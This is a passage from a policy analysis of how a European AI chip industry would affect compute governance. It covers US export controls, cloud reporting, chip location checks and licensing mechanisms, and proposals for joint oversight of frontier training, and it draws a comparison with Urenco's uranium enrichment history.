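Even if the Commission's planned foundry starts pilot production on schedule, it would not produce large volumes before the mid-2030s. Taiwan would then have no say over exports of the foundry's chips, and the host government could decide on them under the EU's dual-use regulation. The host government could also order the foundry to deliver chips despite a US ban, as France ordered Dresser-France to ship its compressors in 1982.

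The Commerce Department could respond by cutting the factory off from spare parts, design software and the toolmakers' engineers. China's chipmaker SMIC provides some evidence of how quickly that would do damage. SMIC still makes Huawei's AI chips four years after the American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, but it could call on engineers from other countries, and it tolerates a defect rate that would ruin a commercial foundry. A European factory might run for months or even years with falling output, which would give governments time to negotiate.

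Korean memory makers could also refuse to supply the factory's customers, and the foreign company behind its manufacturing process could withdraw the license.

### A supply chain without American tools

To escape the foreign direct product rule, European chipmakers would have to replace American design software, American chipmaking machines and every American part in their other machines, including ordinary chips. No European program aims to do this. ASML's EUV light source alone took more than a decade to develop, and many projects of that kind would have to succeed together, so escaping the rule even in the 2040s seems optimistic.

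Washington would keep some influence even then. It could forbid American citizens to work for the chipmaker, as it did for China's advanced factories in 2022. It could also threaten to cut the company off from American banks and customers, as it did to drive Total out of Iran. A chipmaker that hoped to sell to Amazon or Microsoft would have at least as much to lose as Total did.

The first supply chain to escape American control will probably belong to China, the main target of export denial.

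| | What American law could reach | Who else could withhold supply | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| European design, made by TSMC | Design software, TSMC's tools, the finished chip | Taiwan, South Korea, TSMC itself | Now for small volumes; about 2030 for training chips |
| European design, made in Europe | Design software, the factory's tools and parts, the finished chip | South Korea, Japan, the company that licenses the process | Pilot production 2030–2033 |
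| No American tools or software | American staff, and companies that need the American market | South Korea, Japan, China for some metals | 2040s at the earliest |

### Denying tools and chips

Governments have five main instruments for compute-based governance, and a European chip industry would affect them differently.

| Instrument | Effect of more suppliers and jurisdictions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
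| Denial of tools | Unchanged | European factories would buy tools, not sell them |
| Denial of chips | Weaker, slightly at first | A new seller would want Chinese customers |
| Reporting by sellers and cloud operators | Weaker unless governments share records | Customers can split a training run among operators |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Depends on common standards | Each new designer has to build them in |
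| Legal duties on developers | Unchanged by chips, stronger with data centers | The duties apply whatever chips a developer uses |

The Netherlands and Japan can already refuse to restrict chipmaking tools, and the MATCH Act dispute is about that power. A European foundry might make the EU stricter on tool exports. The EU's main commercial interest in those exports is now ASML's sales, but a foundry would compete with SMIC and gain from SMIC's lack of good machines.

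A European chipmaker with few customers would want to sell to China, as ASML does. American law would still forbid most of those sales, but European officials would have to help enforce it against a company their taxpayers had subsidized.

Europeans might also think the rules unfair. Washington still grants licenses case by case for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If Nvidia could sell to a Chinese buyer and VSORA could not, Europeans would have the same grievance that Japan had over Komatsu in 1981. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would partly remove the problem by barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

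Without American tools in the chain, Washington would have to ask for European consent, as it did in CoCom.

### Reports from sellers and cloud operators

Cloud operators already record much of what a regulator would want to know, including how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses software that used such data to recognize training jobs with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

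Customers can also split up a training job. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8×10^23 operations to train, and an analysis that Ansari cites showed that a developer could in theory have hidden this as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Developers could evade larger limits the same way. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent 640 from each of five operators and stay below the American limit of about 760 at each. The five sites would have to coordinate over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, in one case synchronizing the sites only every 38 minutes, but no one has shown that the method can match the largest clusters.

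More operators in more countries would make such splitting easier unless governments pooled their records. The chip designer's nationality matters less. Sellers' reports are already incomplete because Google designs chips for its own data centers. European designers would add a few more sets of records, which the Commission could obtain under EU law. American officials might find them harder to get, since Chips Act 2.0 would require companies to tell the Commission when a foreign government asked about their supply chains.

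### Functions built into chips

A new chip designer could matter most for hardware-enabled mechanisms, because these need the designer's cooperation. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on AI compute, some of them built into chips, and rates how ready each one is.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Works today in at least one form | 8 | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
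| Needs engineering but no new science | 5 | Location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | 6 | Meters that count a chip's operations, off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only when several parties sign cryptographically |

None of the eight mechanisms that regulators can use today requires any change to a chip, so all eight would also apply to a European accelerator.

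Meters would change this, because they would have to be part of the chip. One design, which nobody has built, would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip would stop working properly unless the blocks received a newly signed license. Each block needs 40,000 transistors, so together they would use half a percent of an H100's. Another design, also unbuilt, would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip.

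Ansari cites estimates that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to spread. If work started in 2027, the features would come into wide use between 2032 and 2035. Ansari expects that it will become too late to impose them between about 2032 and 2036, as training spreads over many sites and countries under export controls build their own factories. A European foundry would open at about the same time, but it would not by itself prevent the features from being imposed, because the EU could require them by law.

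Export denial and training oversight also have different hardware requirements. Export denial needs a mechanism that still works when a hostile state has the chip and a laboratory that can take it apart. A regulator overseeing training in Europe mostly has to worry about companies that want to avoid paperwork or cost. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as firmware that runs only if the manufacturer has signed it, could in principle be enough against these companies. A European designer could therefore support training oversight with simpler technology than export denial needs.

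### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The most advanced of these chip functions is the location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* includes the researcher Erich Grunewald's explanation of how it works. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip proves its identity cryptographically in its reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, because that round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

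Researchers have tried the method on H100s, and a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. The method cannot identify a building because it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method works for other companies' chips too. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Google tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centers.

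Nvidia has made such tracking a condition for some customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software can track the chips for American government audits. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A European accelerator would make it more realistic for a German neocloud to reject Nvidia's condition and buy from someone else.

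The Chip Security Act would turn location checks into law. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, describes two phases:

- Within 180 days, covered chips would need a way to verify their location before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.
- Within a year, the Commerce and Defense departments would assess further features, such as protection against tampering and checks on what a chip is computing. The Commerce Department could require them up to two years later.

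The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the chip security bill by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the bill to the annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed. As of 4 December, the text of the defense bill had not come out and none of the three bills was law.

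House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gave exporters several ways to comply, including audits, location signals and periodic certificates that every chip was accounted for. Only companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, could issue the certificates, which would bother European operators. If the final law keeps this rule, Amazon could certify its own chips in Frankfurt, while a German competitor there would have to accept audits or location signals.

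The chip industry has opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," although Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's engineers told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a more serious objection, that hackers could exploit the new function in every country that relies on American chips. That risk is small for signals that only confirm a location and much larger for a function that lets someone switch chips off remotely.

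### What a common standard would ask of a new designer

No government has written a common standard for these functions, but one would probably include three features of Nvidia's H100: a secret key burned into each chip at the factory, a requirement that firmware have a valid signature to run, and a way for the chip to prove its identity to a remote computer. A European designer would need all three, plus serial numbers in a shared registry and records of who bought each chip.

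The chip area would cost little, but the designer would have to plan for the key and signature checks before manufacture, because it cannot add them to finished silicon. This is a burden for a start-up, but open-source designs for the security part exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. The European Chip Design Platform could offer one of them as a ready-made circuit block. European chips would then have the feature from their first generation, while governments elsewhere would have to wait years for older chips without it to wear out.

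Governments would still have to agree on who runs the servers and who may see the location data. A French chipmaker is unlikely to accept a standard that requires reporting its customers' locations only to Washington. It might accept one that requires reporting them to the host government, which would share specified facts with others.

### Developers' duties and the gigafactories

More chip suppliers would leave the legal duties on developers unchanged, because the thresholds apply whoever made the chips. Data centers matter more. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 accelerators. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the estimate for an H100, they would together perform 4×10^19 operations per second:

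4×10^19 operations per second × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 3×10^26 operations

A gigafactory devoted to one training run would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 in about three days and California's threshold of 10^26 in 29 days. The gigafactories will have newer chips. With Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, the 90-day total would be around 7×10^26. Europe could also pass the AI Act's threshold without the gigafactories. JUPITER's 24,000 accelerators could do so in about 12 days, and the 18,000 chips Mistral announced for its data center near Paris could do so in about 16, even if they were no faster than H100s.

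These totals are large by legal standards but not by those of the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish figures for newer models, so a comparison with late 2026 requires extrapolation. If the largest training run of early 2024 took 5×10^25 operations and that figure has doubled every six months since, the largest runs now take about 2.5×10^27. A gigafactory would need two years to complete one at H100 speeds, or more than ten months with B200s.

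*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, cites research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. On that trend, matching the best models of late 2026 would take about 3×10^26 operations by the end of 2028, which one gigafactory could perform in 90 days at H100 speeds. The gigafactories could therefore use American chips to train models about as capable as those that now worry regulators, before a European foundry has made any chips.

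A regulator with a training data center on its territory could send inspectors, demand the operator's records and, as a last resort, cut off the electricity. When a model is trained in Texas, the European Commission can only fine the company or keep the model off the EU market. The AI Act does not fully use the host's advantage, because its duties depend on putting a model on the EU market. A company that trained a model in Europe and kept it for its own use might fall outside them.

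### How much self-sufficiency would take

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that control of the whole AI supply chain is "structurally infeasible for almost any country." It divides the chain into layers, from minerals and energy through chips and networks to data, models and applications, and finds a few dominant suppliers at many of them. It ranks the EU's member states as leaders in every layer except computing hardware. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its dependencies, adds suppliers and partners, and insists on standards that let it switch suppliers.

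Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC give money to Brookings and would lose from most sovereignty programs. Brookings's conclusion still fits the evidence, since even the United States relies on Dutch lithography, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. It does not rule out the narrower goal of a second supplier for the things a country needs most.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets a much higher bar for AI sovereignty. In an essay in *The Moonshot* prompted by the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's models, Leicht (2026) argues that only a developer at the frontier gives a country sovereignty, and that "fast followers", companies such as Mistral that stay some months behind the leaders, do not. On this view, if the United States keeps the best models to itself and those models determine economic and military strength, a slightly worse model offers no protection.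 If the United States does export its best models, importing models is cheaper than making them.

Leicht estimates that a project to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, shared among the EU, Canada, Australia and any others that joined. More than half would pay for about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centers to hold them. That is six times as many chips as five gigafactories would have. Another $65 billion would go to staff and about $80 billion to winning over voters, through cheaper electricity and payments to towns that host data centers. Leicht is not a chip specialist and offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

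The United States could stop such a project by refusing to sell the chips, and Leicht's answer is for Europe to threaten to withhold EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Europe would then be using its leverage over chips to protect a European AI developer instead of helping to deny chips to China. Leicht calls this highly risky and does not expect governments to attempt the project.

The dilemma leaves out temporary cutoffs such as the June order, which lasted nineteen days. A model a year behind the frontier would have been poor protection against permanent exclusion, but it could have kept a hospital or tax office working during the order. Leicht accepts that followers are useful where the frontier does not matter, and it probably does not matter for most public services.

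### The case that more suppliers would weaken oversight

Those who fear fragmentation can point out that a single government has often been able to act quickly on compute governance, as the US Commerce Department did with its October 2022 export controls. If Europe had its own chips and factories, the same step would require European consent, and each additional government involved could delay it or demand something in return. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some researchers expect, months of delay could matter.

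Controlling the supply of chips also gives a country influence over the rules for using them. Egan argues that the country that deploys the most compute around the world will shape how others use it, and wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. The AI Diffusion Framework would have used this influence by making reports on training runs a condition of access to chips. An ally with its own accelerators could refuse such a condition, and so could third-country data centers that bought the ally's chips.

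Competition could also weaken oversight. Governments would own, regulate and buy from a European developer they had funded. Leicht's project would need support from national security officials, trade ministries and treasuries, and would have to release models quickly to justify its cost. Governments would then find it hard to block a release after poor safety test results. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly out of concern for European companies' competitiveness.

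The worry about veto holders applies mainly to export denial and to the distant future, because American law would still apply to European chips for at least another decade. The argument about influence assumes that Washington would use its influence for oversight. Washington started to do so in its January 2025 framework but never enforced the framework. Egan also warns that relying too much on restrictions could drive allies toward other suppliers, so using the influence may weaken it. The argument about competitive pressure is harder to answer, but that pressure would come from a European frontier developer, which could use American chips, not from a European factory.

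### The case that they would strengthen it

American oversight of training has depended on who was president. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order and then dropped the AI Diffusion Framework before its reporting requirement took effect, while the EU's rules stayed in force. If several governments could each require information, a policy change by one of them would weaken oversight less.

This would help only if the other governments could enforce their rules against Washington's wishes. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought unfair to American companies. The European Commission could face the same threat if it fined an American AI developer, and it would have reason to back down if Europe relied on American accelerators. European chips would weaken that threat, which is probably their most important benefit for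 training oversight.

García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that rules without computing capacity behind them fail when they matter most, because whoever controls the chips and models can cut off access. In their account of the June cutoff, Anthropic had ninety minutes to limit two models to American citizens and withdrew them worldwide instead. They propose that countries other than the United States and China share enough computing capacity to move their most important services, test models and keep working during a disruption. These countries would still be dependent, but they could survive a cutoff and negotiate to restore access.

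The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and blames export denial itself for the lack of international safety rules. The essay argues that compute governance began as a way to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and that American officials turned it into a way to hold back China, which would have to take part in any worldwide rules. China did set up a network of AI safety organizations in February 2025, which suggests some willingness to cooperate. But the essay gives little evidence that China would have accepted inspections if the United States had kept selling it chips. Its best point is that a government seen as running a blockade will find it hard to act as a neutral inspector, and the EU could do so more easily than the United States.

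Most of the benefits in García-Herrero and Dutta's plan do not require European chips. A shared data center full of Nvidia accelerators would keep running for years after sales stopped, long enough to outlast a dispute or a presidential term. That would change if the US could disable the chips. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expired, so a European reserve of such chips could become nearly useless soon after a dispute began. Whether Europe needs its own accelerators to keep its own rules may therefore depend on who controls the licenses for American ones.

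## Proposals for joint oversight of frontier training

Several proposals would have governments share decisions about advanced AI that Washington now makes largely alone. They differ most in how they would treat a country that refuses to cooperate. Proposals that would punish refusal by withholding chips depend on who can make chips, while those that rely on promises or inspections would work much the same regardless of who makes them.

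### Belfield's four institutions

The most complete scheme comes from Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) uses nuclear energy as the model for four institutions that would develop over years or decades.

Under the national rules that come first, developers would tell their government before starting a training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 operations for now. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval, as companies do before launching a rocket. Auditors would receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centers use their chips, and regulators could hold back a model that failed independent tests.

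An International AI Agency would then make these national rules compatible. It would set safeguards, inspect facilities and help countries benefit from AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. It could grow out of the cooperation among government AI safety institutes. Belfield doesn't expect inspections soon, since the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection rules. He thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China.

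The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's oversight of training by restricting chip exports. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had certified. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, and a registry to track them could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and hardware-enabled mechanisms would follow, and governments would tie sales to certification only in the last phase.

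Belfield expects the countries that make chips to join out of self-interest. Once they had strict rules of their own, they would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven" that attracted developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. The fourth institution is a joint training project led by the United States.

### When withholding chips works as a penalty

Suppose a country with a large data center expels the agency's inspectors, and the agreement's members stop selling it chips. Its installed chips keep working, but if the largest training runs continue to double in size every six months, they will be sixteen times as large after two years. A data center that could have completed one in three months at the time of the expulsion would then need four years. Belfield relies on this effect when he argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile.

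The penalty keeps a country away from the frontier without stopping its progress. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Egan cites, then two years after the cutoff the same data center could train models that would originally have taken eight times as much compute. If the danger comes from what a model can do rather than how it ranks against others, the cutoff only delays it.

A country that can make its own chips may not lose even that time. A European foundry inside the agreement would do no harm, because its government would also have to refuse uncertified buyers. If Europe broke the rules, the other members could not stop its foundry from selling to European data centers. They would have to withhold machine parts, design software and Korean memory, which would hurt Europe for as long as its factories depended on them.

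A seller outside the agreement is a bigger problem. According to Belfield, the agreement needs the cooperation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and in 2024 he thought this concentration "unlikely to change for the foreseeable future." He acknowledged that being denied chips gives countries a reason to build their own supply chains, but judged that success was years or decades away. Huawei's AI chips are scarce and slower than Nvidia's, but a country that lost its certification could buy some, and more as Chinese production grows. The penalty works only if every capable chipmaker is in the agreement, so China would eventually have to join.

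If the United States and its chosen suppliers remained the only source, the penalty would be strongest against everyone except the United States. Belfield wrote when American developers still had to report large training runs to the federal government. Since Trump revoked the order that required those reports, the United States has had no federal rules for the agency to certify. Applied literally, the agreement would require Taiwan to stop TSMC from shipping Nvidia's chips to American data centers, which no Taiwanese government would do while it relies on the United States for its defense. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, because it doesn't oblige the five recognized nuclear powers to accept the inspections that other members must. Belfield concedes that critics could call his agreement unfair for similar reasons.

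### A joint project led by the United States

Belfield's allied project would bring the riskiest training runs together in a few very large data centers, with governments and companies sharing the cost. He estimated that a leading training run could cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the data center for it about ten times as much. His closest model is the F-35 fighter program. Allies would pay part of the cost and get access to the results, but the data centers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and the US government would make the final decisions.

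The project would make some kinds of oversight easier. Its managers would have to tell the partners when a training run was due to start and how much compute it would use, so a run would be harder to hide than in a purely national program. They could also share some of this information with China to reassure it. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project, so private developers would have a strong reason to join it.

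That arrangement would weaken if an ally could make comparable chips, because a developer that disliked the project's rules could buy those instead. But the ally would gain influence over the rules. Belfield thinks allies would have some influence even without a complete chip industry, because they could threaten to start their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk American military protection for such a project. If Washington controlled every source of chips, an ally that objected to a decision could only leave, and would lose its chip supply.

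### The Oxford blueprint

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make the project without the United States their first choice. The memo has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and is on the website of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. It is written for "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and data centers but not enough of them to build leading models alone. Such a country can use American or Chinese models and risk losing access, or avoid them and fall behind. The American cutoff of June 2026, seven months after the memo came out, showed that the risk of losing access was real.

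The partners would pool three things:

- **Compute.** The EU's AI factories and planned gigafactories would provide most of the early capacity. The partners could link data centers in several countries for shared training runs.
- **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
- **Data.** Members would share the cost of cleaning data and of paying experts to label it, which is the expensive part, since most training data is already public.

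The talent figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes people who have spent their careers in the United States and might not want to leave, and because citation counts favor older work over recent experience with very large models. The memo's compute shares (75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU) are also rough, because its chart covers about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the 15 million Epoch AI estimated for the whole world three months later.

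The cost estimates start from what xAI spent on its Grok models and assume that costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for data centers.

| Estimated cost, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These prices cover one run and one cluster, not annual budgets, and the price of a run excludes researchers' salaries. The memo warns that the method is unreliable and notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion as early as 2026. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years is about 24 times the price of the 2028 cluster. Leicht priced a project that would match the American leaders, while Abecassis and colleagues hope to get close to the frontier with less compute and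 better methods, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral did. Their figures are best read as the minimum needed to take part. Even so, one 2028 cluster would cost about as much as the EU's whole gigafactory fund, which is meant to support up to five sites.

The blueprint is mainly a plan for developing AI and offers much less on oversight. Members would commit to responsible development and use their joint model to bargain over international rules, but the plan includes no inspectors and no compute threshold. According to one of its notes, a group of governments with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from others. This is a benefit when the technology is safe, but those different interests could also make it harder to hold back a model that had failed its safety tests.

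Two other notes acknowledge that the project would run on American chips and assume that the supply would continue. While the United States and its suppliers are the only source of chips, Washington could stop the project, or sell it chips on the condition that it report its training runs. If the members could make their own accelerators, they could go ahead without American permission, but the project would lose its only outside check. To replace that check, they would need to write inspections into their founding treaty.

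### Layers of control

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a commentary published on 29 April 2026, points to two weaknesses in export denial. Smugglers move chips through third countries, and developers such as DeepSeek get more out of the hardware they have. The commentary recommends that the United States and its partners combine three layers of control, so that an adversary would have to get around all of them. Compute thresholds would limit the training of powerful models, rules on inference would limit who can put which queries to a model and on what scale, and cloud companies would verify their customers.

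This advice is sound for defending against a criminal group that rents its computing power, but weaker against a state, because the layers can fail together. A government that runs its own data center and downloads an openly published model avoids both the cloud checks and the limits on queries. Ansari's survey of inference controls found the same weakness.

The commentary also calls for shared rules, because developers can exploit gaps between national ones. It supports sovereign AI programs for the same reason, arguing that a system in which "no single actor controls every layer" is harder to evade or corrupt. American and Chinese companies now run most of the infrastructure, so the controls last only as long as the American or Chinese government supports them. A second source of chips would change little in this design, because a European cloud company could check its customers whether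 its accelerators came from Nvidia or VSORA. It matters more whether enough large cloud companies answer to other governments.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government has made the newest proposal and the least detailed one. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

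- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham offered the institute's help to other countries. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

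The announcement contains no compute threshold, chip rule or penalty. The guardrail on independent checks would matter most for training oversight, but Britain can't yet show other countries how it would work in law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's tests.

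One advantage of the Compact over Belfield's agreement is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, and therefore the home governments of nearly all frontier developers. Because the Compact has no penalty attached, it would also work the same way if Europe, Japan or India made its own accelerators. But if members later wanted to enforce it by withholding chips, the United States could exempt its own companies because it would control most of the supply. China is unlikely to accept such a penalty, so the Compact will probably have to rely on inspections and publicity.

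### Urenco and the end of an American monopoly

European governments once broke an American hold on another strategic technology, uranium enrichment, and accepted international inspection when they did. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need about 3 percent, and a bomb typically needs around 90. The same type of machine can enrich uranium to either level, so a country that can make reactor fuel has much of what it needs to make a bomb.

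Until the 1970s, American government plants enriched uranium for reactors throughout the non-communist world. In *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the US Congress, Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983) wrote that the United States had sought to dominate the supply to ensure that other countries used nuclear fuel peacefully. Those who want Washington to control AI chips make a similar argument.

The American plants pumped uranium gas through porous walls thousands of times, and electricity made up some 85 percent of their costs. A gas centrifuge spins the gas to move the heavier isotope outward and uses about 5 percent as much power. American officials worried that the centrifuge would also make secret plants easier to build. Union Carbide, a contractor, told them that a small one "would not be too difficult", according to the National Security Archive at George Washington University. The archive's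 *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes an understanding, in place from 1960, among the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret.

Secrecy did not stop the three European countries from developing the centrifuge together. A British minister told Parliament in May 1969 that any agreement would have to include mutual undertakings and safeguards (Hansard 1969). The three governments signed a treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands on 4 March 1970, and it led to the company Urenco. The treaty text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970), had these main terms:

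- Each country could take an equal share in the joint companies, and none could sell centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership.
- A committee with one member from each government had to approve all exports, licenses and transfers of technology unanimously. It also approved the sites of major plants.
- The companies could not make weapons-grade uranium, and the governments promised not to help any country without nuclear weapons to get them. That included West Germany and the Netherlands.
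- The European Atomic Energy Community's safeguards applied to the plants, along with any that members had agreed with the IAEA. Customers in other countries had to accept similar safeguards.
- A member could withdraw after ten years with a year's notice, but the partners then had to arrange for the safeguards to continue.

The unanimous vote resembled CoCom's rule, but it covered a single technology that the members owned together.

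American policy then helped Urenco grow. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders, including those from European utilities, because officials expected hundreds of new reactors and thought their enrichment plants were fully booked. Their forecasts were about ten times too high. Montange (1986), in the law journal article *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, argued that refusing new orders forced foreign governments to build their own plants. That fits Eurodif, the French-led competitor, better than Urenco, which the three governments had agreed on four years earlier. By 1983 the American share of the market had fallen to 60 percent, and the United States was charging $140 for a unit of enrichment that foreign suppliers sold for $100 to $120. Urenco supplied 31 percent of the world market in 2013, according to the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor.

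The United States eventually invited the technology in, agreeing with the three governments in 1992 on a plant that would use European centrifuges. The plant now operates in New Mexico. The IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community inspect the company (Urenco 2017).

### The theft for Pakistan

In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge blueprints from Urenco's Dutch operation. Pakistan bought the other equipment it needed from several suppliers and built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. According to the National Security Archive, American and allied attempts to stop it were half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first. The technology later spread to North Korea and to Iran, whose program stayed largely secret until 2002.

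Khan's theft gives people who fear more suppliers a strong case, because an American monopoly would have left him fewer programs to steal from. He stole from an allied program that the United States did not control, within a few years of its founding, and the theft helped Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, build a bomb. The treaty's ban on assisting weapons programs applied to governments and did not stop an employee.

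A monopoly would not have been safe either. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the American-led Manhattan Project. Union Carbide had also concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small centrifuge plant in secret, and more quickly with foreign help, so Pakistan could probably have built one without the theft, but years later.

The case for more suppliers rests on the plants declared by the three governments behind Urenco. Those plants ended American dominance of uranium enrichment, yet international inspection came to cover more of the industry, because the governments had required it for their partnership and its exports. No inspector is known to have found a Urenco plant making weapons-grade uranium. The rules against misuse survived competition, but the attempt to keep the technology secret failed.

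### Where chips differ from enriched uranium

| | Uranium enrichment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item under international export rules | One to three companies at many steps |
| What a thief needs | Blueprints, and parts from ordinary suppliers | A complete factory, its suppliers and years of practice |
| What an inspector can measure | The amount of uranium and its enrichment | The number of chips, and what operators' records show about their use |
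| Clear forbidden use | Making weapons-grade uranium | None yet |
| Value of a stockpile | Fuel keeps for years | Chips fall behind newer ones within a few years |

A theft like Khan's would do less damage in chipmaking. Someone who stole the plans of a European accelerator would still need a factory like TSMC's to make it, and China has spent years trying to copy ASML's machines. The closer equivalent to Khan's blueprints is a trained model, which a thief can copy and run on any sufficiently large set of chips. In 2024 Belfield cited a finding that no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. A joint project in which several countries hold copies of a model would have the same weakness as Urenco, even if all of its chips were American.

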